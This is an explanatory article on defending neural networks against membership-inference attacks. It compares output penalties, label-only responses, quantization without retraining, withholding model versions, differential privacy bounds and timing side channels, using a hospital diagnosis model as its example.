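The defence pairs up training records at random, sorts each record's confidence vector from highest to lowest, and measures how far apart the two sorted lists are. Suppose the network gives two diagnoses probabilities of 99% and 1% for one patient, and 30% and 70% for another. Sorted, these become 99% and 1%, and 70% and 30%. The penalty pushes the two lists together, so the network can't be much surer about some training records than others. Because the lists are sorted, the patients can still have different diagnoses. The number λ sets the penalty's strength.

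This penalty cut the accuracy of Yuan and Zhang's attack to around 50%, no better than guessing, when the attacker did not know about the defence, with little loss of prediction accuracy. When the attacker knew about the penalty and trained shadow models with it, the attack was more accurate, though still less accurate than against an undefended network. Part of the protection therefore depends on keeping the defence secret. Yuan and Zhang measured only average accuracy, so a few patients might still be easy to identify with confidence.

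They compared this with adversarial regularization, in which the engineers train an attacker and penalize the network when the attacker succeeds. Adversarial regularization worked well when they pruned individual weights or whole channels, but gave a poor balance of accuracy and privacy when they pruned filters. Shang and colleagues designed a defence specifically for networks pruned in several rounds.

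Li and colleagues suggest several other measures, most of which they did not test directly. One is to return only the predicted label. They cite the weaker results of their adapted version of RMIA, which uses a single probability instead of the full confidence vector. But a probability still reveals more than a label, so this does not show how well the measure would work. Attackers also have methods for models that return only labels, such as checking whether the label stays the same after small changes to the record. Returning only the label would also prevent a doctor from seeing whether the model was 55% or 99% sure.

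Another suggested defence is to quantize without retraining. Retraining during quantization can leak a lot about which examples were in the training set. An attacker who could query both the original VGG16 classifier and an eight-bit version retrained during quantization had a TPR of 81% at 0.1% FPR. The two language models that Li and colleagues quantized without retraining showed no similar jump in leakage. For BERT, this was partly because quantization damaged the model, reducing its accuracy on its training sentences by 33%. GPT-2 is better evidence for the defence because it stayed about as accurate.

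Engineers could also retrain the compressed network on separate data. In the closest test, Li and colleagues retrained a pruned network on 10% of its original training data. An attack that used both versions of the network had a balanced accuracy of 64.2% on the reused records and 61.0% on the rest. Leaving a record out of retraining helped a little, but the original training had already exposed it. The people in the separate data would also become members of a training set, so that data should be public or harmless.

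A company can do much more by offering only one version of a model. With a ResNet-18 trained on Mini-ImageNet, an attacker who could query both the original and a 70%-pruned copy found 40.4% of members at 0.1% FPR. The two attacks that Li and colleagues ran on a single version found at most 1.2%, though stronger attacks might narrow this gap. Withholding a version requires no retraining and doesn't make the remaining model less accurate, but customers can no longer choose between a more accurate model and a cheaper one.

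Reducing overfitting can also improve the model. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on 13,500 images and another on 20,000. The larger training set raised test accuracy from 70% to 89% and lowered the balanced accuracy of their attack on the original and pruned versions from 72.2% to 61.7%. Few hospitals can find 50% more patients, but those that can would get a more accurate model and protect patients better.

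### Differential privacy

None of these measures limits what a better attack might achieve. Differential privacy does. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, and imagine that it also trains one without a particular patient. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models, each with some probability. Training is differentially private if removing any one record changes these probabilities only slightly. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

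P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets how much the probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Li and colleagues used a δ of 0.00001. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the patient's record would make no difference.

Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to flag this patient as a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR), so the TPR is at most e^ε times the FPR, plus δ. Applying the inequality in both directions also limits balanced accuracy to about e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

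| ε | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 6.9 or more | At least 99.9% | 100% |

In the region where 10,000 of 100,000 patients are members, if ε were 1, an attacker who wrongly flagged 90 people could correctly flag at most 27. Ignoring δ, ε would have to be above 5.1 for 95% of the attacker's accusations to be correct, as Jebreel and colleagues require.

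Because S can be any set of models, the bound holds for any attack, even one by somebody who knows the architecture, the training algorithm, the weights and every other patient's record. Only the random numbers that the hospital used in training have to stay secret, so extracting the architecture through a side channel does not let an attacker exceed the bound.

The usual defence changes how the network learns. At each training step, the algorithm calculates how each record would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Yuan and Zhang explain that the noise needed for a given ε grows with the number of steps and with the share of the data used in each. A small hospital therefore has to add more noise than a large one using the same batch size, because each batch contains a larger share of the small hospital's patients. Yuan and Zhang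 found that the method could hardly achieve a good balance between privacy and accuracy.

Li and colleagues kept the noise low to preserve accuracy, setting it at 0.2 and 0.5 times the largest adjustment one record could make. These settings give ε values of 707 and 32.9. At 32.9, e^ε is about 200 trillion, so the formal bound allows an attack that is right practically every time. Even so, the balanced accuracy of their best attack on the ResNet-18 fell from 86.5% to 73.4% at the lower noise level and 71.6% at the higher. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 40.4% to 13.2% and 10.2%, respectively.

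This result is consistent with the bound, which covers the worst case over every possible attack and dataset. Limiting each record's influence and adding a little noise probably also made it harder for the network to memorize individual images. Weak noise can therefore make these particular attacks less effective, but a better attack might still succeed.

Engineers can prune or quantize a differentially private network without weakening its privacy guarantee, as long as they don't use the training records again. Retraining on those records needs noise too, and its ε adds to that of the original training. By the simplest accounting, original training at ε = 1 followed by five rounds of pruning and retraining at ε = 1 each would give a total of 6. That total would also hold against an attacker who could query all the versions.

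### Does the guarantee cover timing?

Kalyanapu and colleagues write that differential privacy does not work against their power-gating attack. For membership inference, this conflicts with the definition of differential privacy. How long a network takes, which exit it uses and whether AMX powers down depend on the trained model, the input and the hardware, with no further access to the training data, so the guarantee covers them just as it covers confidence scores.

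Their attack flagged 78% of members and 16% of non-members, a ratio of about 4.9. If members and non-members come from the same population, differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, so no attack could reach 4.9 against a model trained with an ε below about 1.6. Differentially private training with a small ε would therefore weaken the attack, whether the attacker read the model's answers or timed the processor.

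Kalyanapu and colleagues may have meant something narrower. They describe differentially private training as limiting a record's effect on the model's output, and mention it alongside hiding confidence scores. Some methods protect only the output, by adding noise to it after the model has run, and these would not hide which exit the model took. Kalyanapu and colleagues may also have been thinking of the low noise levels that keep models accurate, at which differential privacy guarantees almost nothing.

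Their attack also reveals information about a model's users, such as which expert in a mixture of experts handled a request. Differentially private training does not protect users, because their requests are not in the training data. To hide the choice of expert by software alone, the model could run every expert and discard the unneeded results. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that a model that normally uses two of its 16 experts would then take up to eight times as long.

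The guarantee is also limited to the finished model, so somebody who watches the hardware while the hospital trains the model could learn things that the bound does not cover.

### Secrecy or less memorization?

Even if a hospital hid its model's architecture perfectly, an attacker who guessed a related architecture would still identify about 400 people instead of 500 in the region with 10,000 members, going by the ResNet-34 results of Carlini and colleagues. The attacks that Galichin and colleagues tested still identified at least about half as many members when they used a very different architecture. Hiding the architecture makes no difference to attacks that don't imitate the target model.

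Reducing memorization protects against all of these attackers, and can protect much more than secrecy does. At ε = 1, the limit of 27 people in the same region holds whatever the attacker knows. Weaker measures, such as more training data, don't guarantee a limit, but they still work after somebody identifies the architecture. A hospital that relies on keeping the architecture secret can lose that protection permanently if it leaks once or an employee names the network in a research paper.

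Companies still have reasons to hide an architecture, since it may be commercially valuable and Park and colleagues found that knowing it made evasion attacks considerably more successful. Some of the same measures also protect other information. Renting a whole machine, for example, would stop other tenants from using the power-gating attack to infer membership directly.

The main argument against reducing memorization is that it lowers accuracy, and the loss may be greatest for the patients who most need protection. A patient with a very unusual combination of symptoms is easy to identify if the network has memorized their record, but that record may also be the network's only example of the combination. If the hospital limits what the network can learn from any one person, the network will probably be worse at diagnosing the next patient with that combination.
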